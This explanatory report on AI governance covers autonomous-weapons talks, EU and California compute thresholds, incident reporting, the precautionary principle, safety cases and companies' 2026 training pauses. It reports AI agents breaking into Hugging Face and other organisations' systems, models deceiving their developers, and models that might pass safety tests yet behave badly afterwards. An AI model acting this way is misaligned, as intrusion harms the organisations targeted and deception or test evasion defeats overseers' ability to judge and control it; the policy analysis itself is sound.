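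About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so the majority could not outvote them. Diplomats said Russia's procedural objections had led to some formal sessions being cancelled. On 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", though Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026. One diplomat from a country that favours new law found the result disappointing but said it could have been much worse.

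Supporters could now negotiate outside the convention, as other governments did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would then avoid its consensus rule and no longer need Russian or American consent. But the United States, Russia and China have not joined either of those treaties. They could also stay out of a ban on autonomous weapons, which would then leave out some of the countries most able to build them.

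### Models that anyone can download

Article 53 of the EU AI Act frees developers of open-weight, open-source models from some paperwork, but "this exception shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks" (European Commission's *Article 53*). The regulatory gap comes from how laws identify the riskiest models.

The compute thresholds in EU and California law both miss DeepSeek's V3. Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters a model uses at each step by the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in its training data, and then by six. For V3 that is 37 billion × 14.8 trillion × 6, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU's threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, is about three times higher, and California's is about 30 times higher. The Commission can still classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but SB 53 as it stands gives California no such discretion.

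Penalties are also less useful against open-weight models. The Commission can restrict a model's sale in Europe, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. A fine works only if the company has something to lose in the country that imposes it, and a foreign developer that gives its model away may have nothing to lose there.

### Incidents abroad

When a model causes a serious incident, the law generally requires its developer to tell only the authority that regulates it. Providers in the EU report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. In California, they report to the Office of Emergency Services. Neither law requires an American company to warn a foreign government that an AI agent has been in that government's computers.

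The reporting thresholds are another obstacle to disclosure. SB 53 requires a developer to report losing control of a model if this causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer can also be reportable, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare intrusion hurt nobody, so OpenAI could probably have left it unreported in California as well as in Australia. Europe's definition is broader and includes serious harm to property and breaches of fundamental rights, but an agent reading aggregated statistics might not meet it either.

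In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, listed such incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, Punto Informatico reports. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss of control (European Commission's *AI scientific panel*). Trahan's revised bill would expand incident reporting, according to Lau and colleagues, and Australia has promised a reporting law. If many countries pass separate laws, a company whose agent causes an incident across 20 countries may have to file 20 reports, each with its own deadline and definition.

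### Countries without rules

In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI examined seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were party to none of them. Only the G7 members were party to all seven. The initiatives were the OECD principles, the G20 principles, the group drafting the Council of Europe convention, a declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

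This measures who took part in the discussions more than who has rules. Most of the seven initiatives were declarations, so a country could join nearly all of them without having a binding law on frontier AI, as Britain did. Some countries have legislated since. Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that contains no penalties, and Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed AI laws later that year.

The companies that build the most capable models are concentrated in the United States and China, so for now a country without rules is more likely to be harmed by a frontier model than to have one developed there. That would change if developers began moving to countries without rules.

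### Do companies run from strict rules?

Regulatory arbitrage means moving a business to wherever the rules suit it best. There is little sign that frontier developers have done this. OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in California, although SB 53 has applied to them since January. Moving would be expensive, and it would not free them from European law as long as they wanted European customers.

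Companies have more often withheld products. In 2024 Meta refused to release in the EU its models that handle both images and text, blaming unpredictable regulation. Apple delayed its iPhone AI features there until the following spring. But Meta was mainly concerned about privacy law and Apple about competition law, so neither case shows that companies are fleeing rules on frontier AI. Nor did either decision put people elsewhere in greater danger, the harm Bremmer and Suleyman expect from gaps in regulation.

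Matt Schruers, who heads an American trade association of technology companies, said in December that inconsistent state laws might likewise lead some services to leave strict states (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

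Strict rules can also spread beyond the places that adopt them. Many companies apply European standards everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making several, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect. In an early AI example, Italy's data-protection authority stopped ChatGPT in 2023, and OpenAI restored the service within a month, adding a form that let people across Europe object to the use of their data for training. There is weaker evidence that European rules have changed frontier safety practices. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but both had published their own safety frameworks in 2023, before the AI Act became law.

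Legislators are copying one another's AI rules. Utah's failed bill had the same compute threshold, revenue limit and 15-day reporting deadline as California's law. New York's governor had her state's act amended to bring it closer to California's, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same compute threshold. An American company could soon face several laws that ask for much the same thing, which weakens the complaint about a patchwork of differing rules.

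Politics has put greater pressure on strict rules. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems in July 2026, just before they were due to start (National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*). Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase the tension. A developer has less reason to move abroad if its own government will press other countries to weaken laws the developer dislikes.

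## Precaution: who must prove that a system is safe

The frontier AI laws of the EU, California and New York require developers to assess or disclose dangers, but a company can train and release a model without official approval. Bremmer and Suleyman's precautionary principle would require more because, they argue in *The AI power paradox*, some of AI's harms could be irreversible and nobody knows how large they might be. Developers would have to prove safety only "above some reasonable threshold", but they do not say where that threshold should be.

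The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is for a new AI model. A company can release a model that nobody understands if a regulator has to prove danger, but not if the company has to prove safety. American law has used both approaches. A drug company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, but under a 1976 law the government had to show that a chemical already on the market posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. Bremmer and Suleyman argue for putting the burden on AI developers. Their observation that only the companies understand most of what their systems can do supports that argument.

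### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy, and its versions differ greatly in what they require. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed to a weak version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This lets governments act before the science is settled, but they must still consider the cost, and it does not say who has to prove what.

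Strong versions of the precautionary principle shift the burden of proof. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and environmentalists issued in 1998, puts it on whoever proposes an activity. The strictest versions forbid an activity until someone has shown that it is harmless.

Bremmer and Suleyman's version lies between the two, because it shifts the burden of proof only for systems above the threshold.

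### Why a careful state needs a careful rival

Suppose a state can deploy a new AI system that has a 95 per cent chance of being safe and bringing a gain of 10, and a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous and causing a loss of 500. Deploying it now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 500, or −15.5, on average. The state could instead wait for a test that reveals whether the system is dangerous but reduces the payoff by 1 whatever the result. It would then deploy only a safe system, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 1, or 8.5, on average.

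If a rival will deploy the same technology whatever the state does, and a disaster would hurt both equally, testing no longer prevents the disaster. The state pays for the test and still faces the 5 per cent chance of losing 500, so waiting is worth −16.5, or −26 if the rival also captures the whole market in the meantime. Deploying at once is still worth −15.5, so a state that is certain its rival will not wait does better to deploy.

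These payoffs form a stag hunt, since each state prefers to wait if the other does. A state does not need much confidence that its rival will wait. If it would lose none of the market by waiting, it should wait whenever it sees more than a 4 per cent chance that the rival will too. If the rival would take the whole market, the threshold rises to about 30 per cent.

The example also assumes that both states would release systems with the same flaw. If each state trains its own system, and each system has a separate 5 per cent chance of causing the disaster, a state that deploys without testing adds a second source of danger to the one its rival has created. Deploying is then worth about −39 and waiting −16.5, so the state should test its system even if its rival does not. The argument that rivals "will do it anyway" is therefore much stronger for a technique that everyone is about to copy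 than for a company's own training run.

The result also depends on the assumed chance of danger and on the assumption that the test is perfect. The test is worth running only if the chance of danger is above 0.2 per cent (1 ÷ 500), and people's estimates of that chance for frontier AI differ by far more than 0.2 percentage points. If the test missed more than about a third of dangerous systems, testing and then deploying the systems that passed would lose more than it gained on average, and the state would do best not to deploy at all.

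### The costs of waiting

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to strong precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that strong precaution forbids every option, including doing nothing, because delay also harms people. A strict drug regulator protects patients from side effects, but other patients die waiting for a drug that would have saved them. A government that holds back AI might likewise delay medical discoveries or let a less careful country take the lead.

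Sunstein still accepted special precautions against catastrophe, and other writers have narrowed the principle to avoid his objection. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) would apply it only where nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care comparatively little about the gains they would give up. Daniel Steel (2014), another philosopher, requires consistency, which rules out any precaution that creates a threat as serious as the one it is meant to prevent. A pause by one country could fail Steel's test if it handed the lead to a reckless rival, a problem that a pause by all the leading countries would avoid.

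Gardiner's condition about gains is hard to apply to AI, because supporters of AI expect the gains to be enormous. In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks how much risk of extinction those gains could justify. In his simplest example, AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. People value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption. Jones works out how many years, T, a society should use AI before switching it off.

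If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the best choice is T = 1/0.01 − 6/0.10, or 40 years. By then consumption would be 55 times as high, and the chance of extinction would have reached about 33 per cent. If extra consumption loses its value faster, so that even unlimited wealth could make life only a sixth better than it is now, T falls to about four and a half years and the accepted risk to about 4 per cent. Both assumptions are common in economics. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI would lengthen their lives, because they would then be weighing the risk of death against the chance to live longer.

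In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) model a new technology that might turn out to be dangerous, with society learning more about the danger over time. The best policy in their model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as people become more confident that it is safe. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly, because they do not bear all of the damage.

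Their result supports a middle course between prohibition and immediate release. This approach suits harms that grow with use, such as fraud or faulty medical advice, better than it suits loss of control. A company can limit a powerful model to a few users and learn from their experience, but a model able to escape human control might do so before anyone outside the laboratory has used it.

### Promising safety without losing the lead

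Governments that fear both catastrophe and a rival would like to limit both danger and delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines when they could promise to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe to no more than about 1 per cent and also to let no stage of development arrive more than 12 months late. Twelve months is roughly the time a rival would need to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

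Whether a government can keep both promises depends on how much protection safety research produces, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, the danger from the final model without protection would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve it almost six times. A laboratory that devoted all its computing power to safety research would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months in total. It has 30 months, because full-speed development takes 18 and the deadline allows 12 more. If safety research were little more than half as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could keep both promises.

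Gan proposes that the laboratory work only on safety for a time and then follow its original development path. Because its computing power doubles every six months, a laboratory that starts development a year late can do the same research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend much of the rest on safety. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to work, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, against 75 per cent at full speed. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

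The 75 per cent and most of the other inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results describe one pessimistic scenario. The model also omits the rival. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan adds a rival that keeps racing. A risk ceiling on the leader alone then lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the chance for the world. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end, when the rival can catch up, with very capable models and weaker safety research. Rules that spread the delay more evenly avoid some of this problem.

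Even a ceiling on risk that sounds strict allows considerable danger. A company that ran a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe every month for 18 months would have a 17 per cent chance of causing one. With three such companies, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe would be about 42 per cent, if the risks were independent.

### How a developer could prove safety

Developers have built their safety policies around capability thresholds. A company decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and tests its models for them. If a model crosses a threshold, the company must have stronger safeguards in place before it continues. Anthropic describes the policy it released in September 2023 as the first of its kind. By the Paris AI summit of February 2025, more than 16 companies had committed to safety plans.

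A safety case comes closer to a real burden of proof. It is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain required safety cases from offshore oil operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. For AI, Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024) distinguish four arguments a developer could make:

- The system is not capable of causing a catastrophe.
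- It is capable, but the controls around it would stop it.
- It could get past the controls, but it is trustworthy and would not try.
- Other AI systems that have earned people's trust judge it to be safe.

The first argument is the easiest to test but stops working as models improve. Developers then have to show that their controls or the model's intentions are reliable, which is much harder. Anthropic said in 2025 that its research had found models could deceive users and pursue unintended goals even after seemingly innocuous training. A model like that might behave well during a test and badly afterwards, so passing a test is weaker evidence of safety than failing one is of danger.

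Someone other than the developer also has to check the evidence. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would have desks, company computers and access comparable to that of internal risk teams. They could publish their findings, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable conclusions.

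OpenAI made the same commitment, but neither company seems to have kept it fully. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits both companies with letting evaluators in, but writes that the evaluators have not been given an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that written risk reports can bind a company that wants to get around them, and points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it treats as its real policy.

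### What competition did to the promises in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its original pledge to pause development if it could not make its models adequately safe. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic was in the position of the lone state in the example, which expects its rival to deploy and sees little point in waiting. Critics saw the change as a retreat, including Nathan Calvin, whose list of complaints appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

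Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), had already proposed a way for companies to avoid this problem. When a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause the relevant work and notify the others, who would pause theirs. All of them would resume only when adequate safeguards were in place, so a careful company would not fall behind its competitors. But competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking competition law, so the scheme probably needs a government's help.

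In the summer, companies paused without any such agreement. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI halted some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. So a company can stop on its own, at least for weeks. But these pauses followed incidents, and precaution would have required the companies to find the weaknesses first.

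On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower progress but not a halt. He gave two reasons: the speed at which AI was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that an extra year or two of safety work could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic committed itself only to the outside evaluators. To limit the pace of progress, Amodei wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate, with an exemption from American competition law, and their governments to then negotiate with authoritarian ones.

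*Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea but did not help work out the details. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for government backing for an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules may be better.

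In November the leading companies were still releasing stronger models. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google also had new models. Anthropic went public that month too, which gave it investors who might object to costly delays.

On 30 November, both companies set out more detailed plans. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) also reports that the company will trial a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve future ones. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

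Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he also asked Congress to let regulators block training or release if a model poses an unacceptable risk, or if it reaches a set level of capability without meeting the matching safety standard. The first condition leaves the regulator to show the danger, while the second is close to the burden of proof that Bremmer and Suleyman wanted.

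OpenAI proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building systems beyond agreed limits. They would first have to show that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control over the future, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They said the September pause had put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage and cited this as a reason for common standards. They were still asking other developers to join them nearly three months after Amodei's first essay.

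The two plans face opposition from both sides. President Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might catch up. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry and wants tighter export controls so that American companies have room to be careful. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI. Amodei calls stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*).

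Anthropic's delay is the clearest example so far of precaution by a single company, since Amodei said that no security incident had caused it. But the delay is short compared with the year or two he asked for in September, and the company's smaller research projects have continued. In January Anthropic will judge for itself whether its safeguards are good enough to begin training, and it says it will wait longer if they are not.

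## Agile and targeted rules: keeping pace and fitting the tool to the risk

Amodei proposes a regulator with the power to block models that fail a safety standard. That standard would need to fit current models, and Bremmer and Suleyman doubt that any fixed standard could fit them for long. In F&D they warn that rules passed today may lose their relevance "in a few months, let alone a few years", and conclude that governments should not tie regulators to inflexible regimes.

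### Why law falls behind

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when few people outside the field had used a general-purpose model. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and legislators added rules for such models to the draft. The Commission could enforce those rules only from August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the Act. Some of the delay was useful, since governments needed time to consult and negotiate, and companies needed time to comply.

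Acting earlier has its own drawback. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can easily change its course but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they understand the effects, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

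Bremmer and Suleyman measure the speed of AI development by the growth in training compute, but their figure of tenfold a year for ten years is too high. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* covers 2010 to May 2024 and finds growth of 5.3-fold a year among models that ranked in the top ten for compute at release. Over ten years that compounds to about 17 million-fold, nearly 300 times less than their claimed five-billion-fold increase. They may have been thinking of language models, whose compute grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024. But language models started small, and their growth slowed to about fivefold a year once they caught up with the largest systems of other kinds, around 2020. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still put the rate at fivefold a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

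Even the lower growth rate is hard for legislators to keep up with. If a law takes three years to make, fivefold annual growth multiplies training compute by 125 in that time. Tenfold annual growth would multiply it by 1,000, while growth at the pace of Moore's law would multiply it by less than three.

However, compute is only a rough guide to what models can do. The best score on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year, while compute has grown exponentially. Models that do not reason step by step had gained only 6 points a year, which suggests that both a new method and larger training runs contributed to the faster progress.

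### What happens to a fixed threshold

Legislators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate a model's compute before training it, and a regulator can apply the rule without testing the model. Under Article 51 of the AI Act (reproduced by ai-act-law.eu), the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

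Better methods and data reduce the compute that a given capability requires. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C FLOP now will take C/gᵗ after t years. With threefold annual improvement, a capability that needed 10²⁵ FLOP needs 10²⁵/9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴, two years later. A developer could then build an equally capable model and stay well below the threshold. The table shows how quickly the Commission would have to lower the threshold to keep covering models with the same capability.

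| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years | The threshold would have to halve every |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 12 months |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7.6 months |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.6 months |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2 months |

DeepSeek's V3 allows a rough check on how quickly training is becoming more efficient. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. V3 came out 21 months later, did at least as well on standard benchmarks and took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth as much. That implies a gain of at least 2.8-fold a year, although some of it may have come from distilling other companies' models, as OpenAI alleges.

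Published estimates cover the whole range in the table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold, based on the falling price of running open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a range of twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, and describes its method as quite unreliable. The highest general estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which gives 16-fold or 60-fold depending on how the results are averaged. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours strict limits on AI development.

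Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains why the estimates differ so much. Developers often keep their training compute secret, benchmarks become too easy for new models within a few years, and researchers are left to estimate the trend from a handful of models. The article's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 50-fold.

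The gain may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large runs more than small ones. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In a comparison that Epoch reproduces, a modern transformer was about six times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the pattern holds, developers with small budgets gain less than the headline figures, and a compute threshold stays useful for longer. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a ten-millionth of the EU's threshold.

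As training runs grow, a fixed threshold also catches models that are no longer exceptional. In 2023, GPT-4 was one of very few models above the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 50 times that much compute. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. The Commission could raise it, but would then miss more of the efficient models. Lowering it would require the Commission's AI Office to supervise many harmless ones.

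A new compute threshold would be only a temporary solution. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that if efficiency keeps improving, a single consumer graphics card might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, at which point no compute threshold would work. Developers can also improve a model's results by letting it run for longer on each problem, which adds nothing to its training compute.

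### Changing rules without a new law

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. The Commission would do so through a delegated act, which lets it amend or add non-essential parts of a law, as LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explains. Parliament and the member states normally have three months to object.

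The Act would let the Commission use this power faster than it has. According to LexisNexis, an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for 2026 but put off work on the other criteria for systemic risk, which could help the Commission catch capable models below the threshold. Bertuzzi reported in April that the Commission had not committed to a new threshold, although experts and EU governments had asked for one.

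Officials can also put details in a code of practice, which companies and outside experts help to write and which can be revised without a parliamentary vote. But a company can refuse to sign, as Meta did with the EU's code for general-purpose models in 2025. Technical standards also supply details that a law leaves out. A law might require a system to be "accurate" and leave a committee of engineers to decide how to measure accuracy. The committee can update its tests as technology changes, but it may take years to agree on the first version.

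Legislators can also write a rule so that it has to be reconsidered. A review clause sets a date for this, and the AI Act requires the Commission to review the Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year. A sunset clause ends the rule unless legislators renew it, which removes obsolete rules but can also remove useful ones by accident. An American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed in this way on 30 September 2025, as the federal government was about to shut down, and Congress took six weeks to revive it.

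The best model for agile rules among states is the Montreal Protocol on ozone. Its parties can use an "adjustment" to tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already controls. The adjustment binds all of them six months after formal notice, without new ratification. The parties try to agree unanimously, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The original 1987 text required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 changed this to a near-complete phase-out by 1996.

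Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI treaty with the same design would let its parties lower a compute threshold by adjustment, but they would need an amendment to start counting compute used after training.

### When revision loosens the rules

In 2026 the EU changed the AI Act quickly, but mainly by postponing deadlines. The Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, education and credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts.

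Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to the technical standards, assessment procedures and official guidelines that companies needed not being ready. Governments can hardly punish companies for failing to meet standards that have not been written. But standards are supposed to be a flexible part of the system, and waiting for them held up the law. The delay also favoured companies that had put off preparing over those that had spent money to be ready on time, which gives all of them a reason to wait next time.

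The Omnibus also tightened some rules. From 2 December 2026 the EU bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The duties for frontier models became enforceable on schedule.

The Omnibus was an ordinary amending law, yet it took only eight months from the Commission's proposal, while the original Act took more than three years. European legislators can evidently work fast when enough governments and companies want the same thing. Part of the lag that Bremmer and Suleyman describe is therefore political, and better procedures would not remove that part.

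### Rules that a rival can rely on

The easier a rule is to relax, the less a rival government can count on it. In the stag hunt described earlier, a state should hold back only if it sees at least a 50 per cent chance that its rival will. Suppose it is 80 per cent confident that the rival will obey a rule while the rule is in force, and 60 per cent confident that the rival will not have relaxed the rule by the time it matters. The chance that the rival holds back is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 per cent, so the state races. If neither side could relax the rule, the chance would be 80 per cent and both could hold back.

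But a rule that nobody can change may become worthless. If a treaty froze the compute threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, a rival could soon train dangerous models without exceeding it.

The best answer to this conflict is to make the goal permanent and put the technical details in annexes that the parties can change. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, and an annex lists the chemicals that inspectors watch most closely. Novichok nerve agents were not on the list when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, but using them as weapons was already illegal. In November 2019, the parties agreed to add them, and the change took effect the following June.

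An AI agreement might similarly commit governments to prevent anyone from building systems that people cannot control, and leave the thresholds and tests to an annex. Agreeing on the goal would be harder than it was for chemical weapons, because AI researchers disagree about which systems might escape control, whereas chemists can establish whether a substance is a nerve agent. Changes to the annex would also be political, because raising a threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP would exempt some companies from the rules entirely.

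Negotiators could make revision more predictable by requiring a larger majority to loosen the annex than to tighten it. They could also set future thresholds in advance, for example by cutting the limit by two-thirds each year unless the parties vote otherwise. Governments would then know the rule years ahead. The schedule could still be wrong. If efficiency improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the limit would be about 11 times too high after two years.

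### Sorting the harms

Targeting depends on what Bremmer and Suleyman call a "living and breathing taxonomy" of AI's possible effects. *The AI power paradox* does not provide one, but it explains how they would sort the harms. Officials would ask whether AI worsens an existing problem, such as the loss of privacy, or creates a new one. They would look for the best place to intervene, such as where companies collect data or sell chips. They would also decide whether voluntary guidance was enough or strict legal enforcement was needed. To do this well, regulators would need direct access to the most important models and staff able to examine them.

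Disinformation is an old problem, and governments can deal with much of it at home, though AI makes it cheaper to create. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has imposed transparency duties, supported by a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content (Cobalt). China also requires clear labels. Labels help people judge material from companies that follow the rules, but a propagandist can run an open-weight model and leave them off. A worldwide ban would be a poor alternative because governments disagree about what counts as disinformation, and some would use it against their critics.

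Biological misuse calls for stricter rules, and the sale of synthetic DNA is a better place to apply them. Someone who gets a dangerous design from an AI model still has to make the organism, and may have to buy synthetic DNA to do it. Suppliers can compare orders with the sequences of known pathogens and check who their customers are. Hart (2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Suleyman have signed an open letter asking Congress for binding rules on suppliers. Such rules would work even if someone had removed the model's guardrails, though a determined buyer could look for a less careful supplier abroad. Developers can also test their models for dangerous biological knowledge and train them to refuse requests for it.

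Loss of control has no comparable supplier to regulate, so governments would have to act before developers train or run the system. Barnett, who works at MIRI, argues that preventing the training of a catastrophically dangerous model is far easier than containing it afterwards. Training might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but only a few could run the finished model. Governments could also never be sure that a rival had deleted every copy. The suitable tools are therefore limits on training, strong security, and safety tests before a company uses a model internally. Most of these would have to apply in every country able to build such a system.

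Different harms can also justify different thresholds, because a specialised model can be dangerous in its own field with far less training compute than a general one. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for most models but 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

However, one general-purpose model can contribute to all three harms, so a separate regulator for each could end up examining the same model three times. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, describes how Amodei would avoid this. Outside evaluators would test every model above a single compute threshold for danger in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. This design is efficient, but any dangerous model below the threshold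 would escape all four tests.

### One treaty or several

Governments face the same choice internationally, between one comprehensive AI treaty and a set of narrow agreements. The political scientists Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term "regime complex" in 2004 for a group of overlapping international agreements on one subject with no single authority above them. AI governance seems to be developing into one. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2024) paper, interest in a single global institution faded within a year because the problems were too diverse, the actors too varied and relations between states too difficult. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* also cautions the UN against creating a broad AI agency without a specific mandate.

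The strongest argument for a single treaty is that negotiators can trade concessions across subjects. For example, China might accept limits on training in return for access to chips, but not if the two were negotiated separately. A comprehensive treaty could also cover unforeseen harms. But such treaties usually take a long time. Governments negotiated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea from 1973 to 1982, it took effect in 1994, and the United States has never joined.

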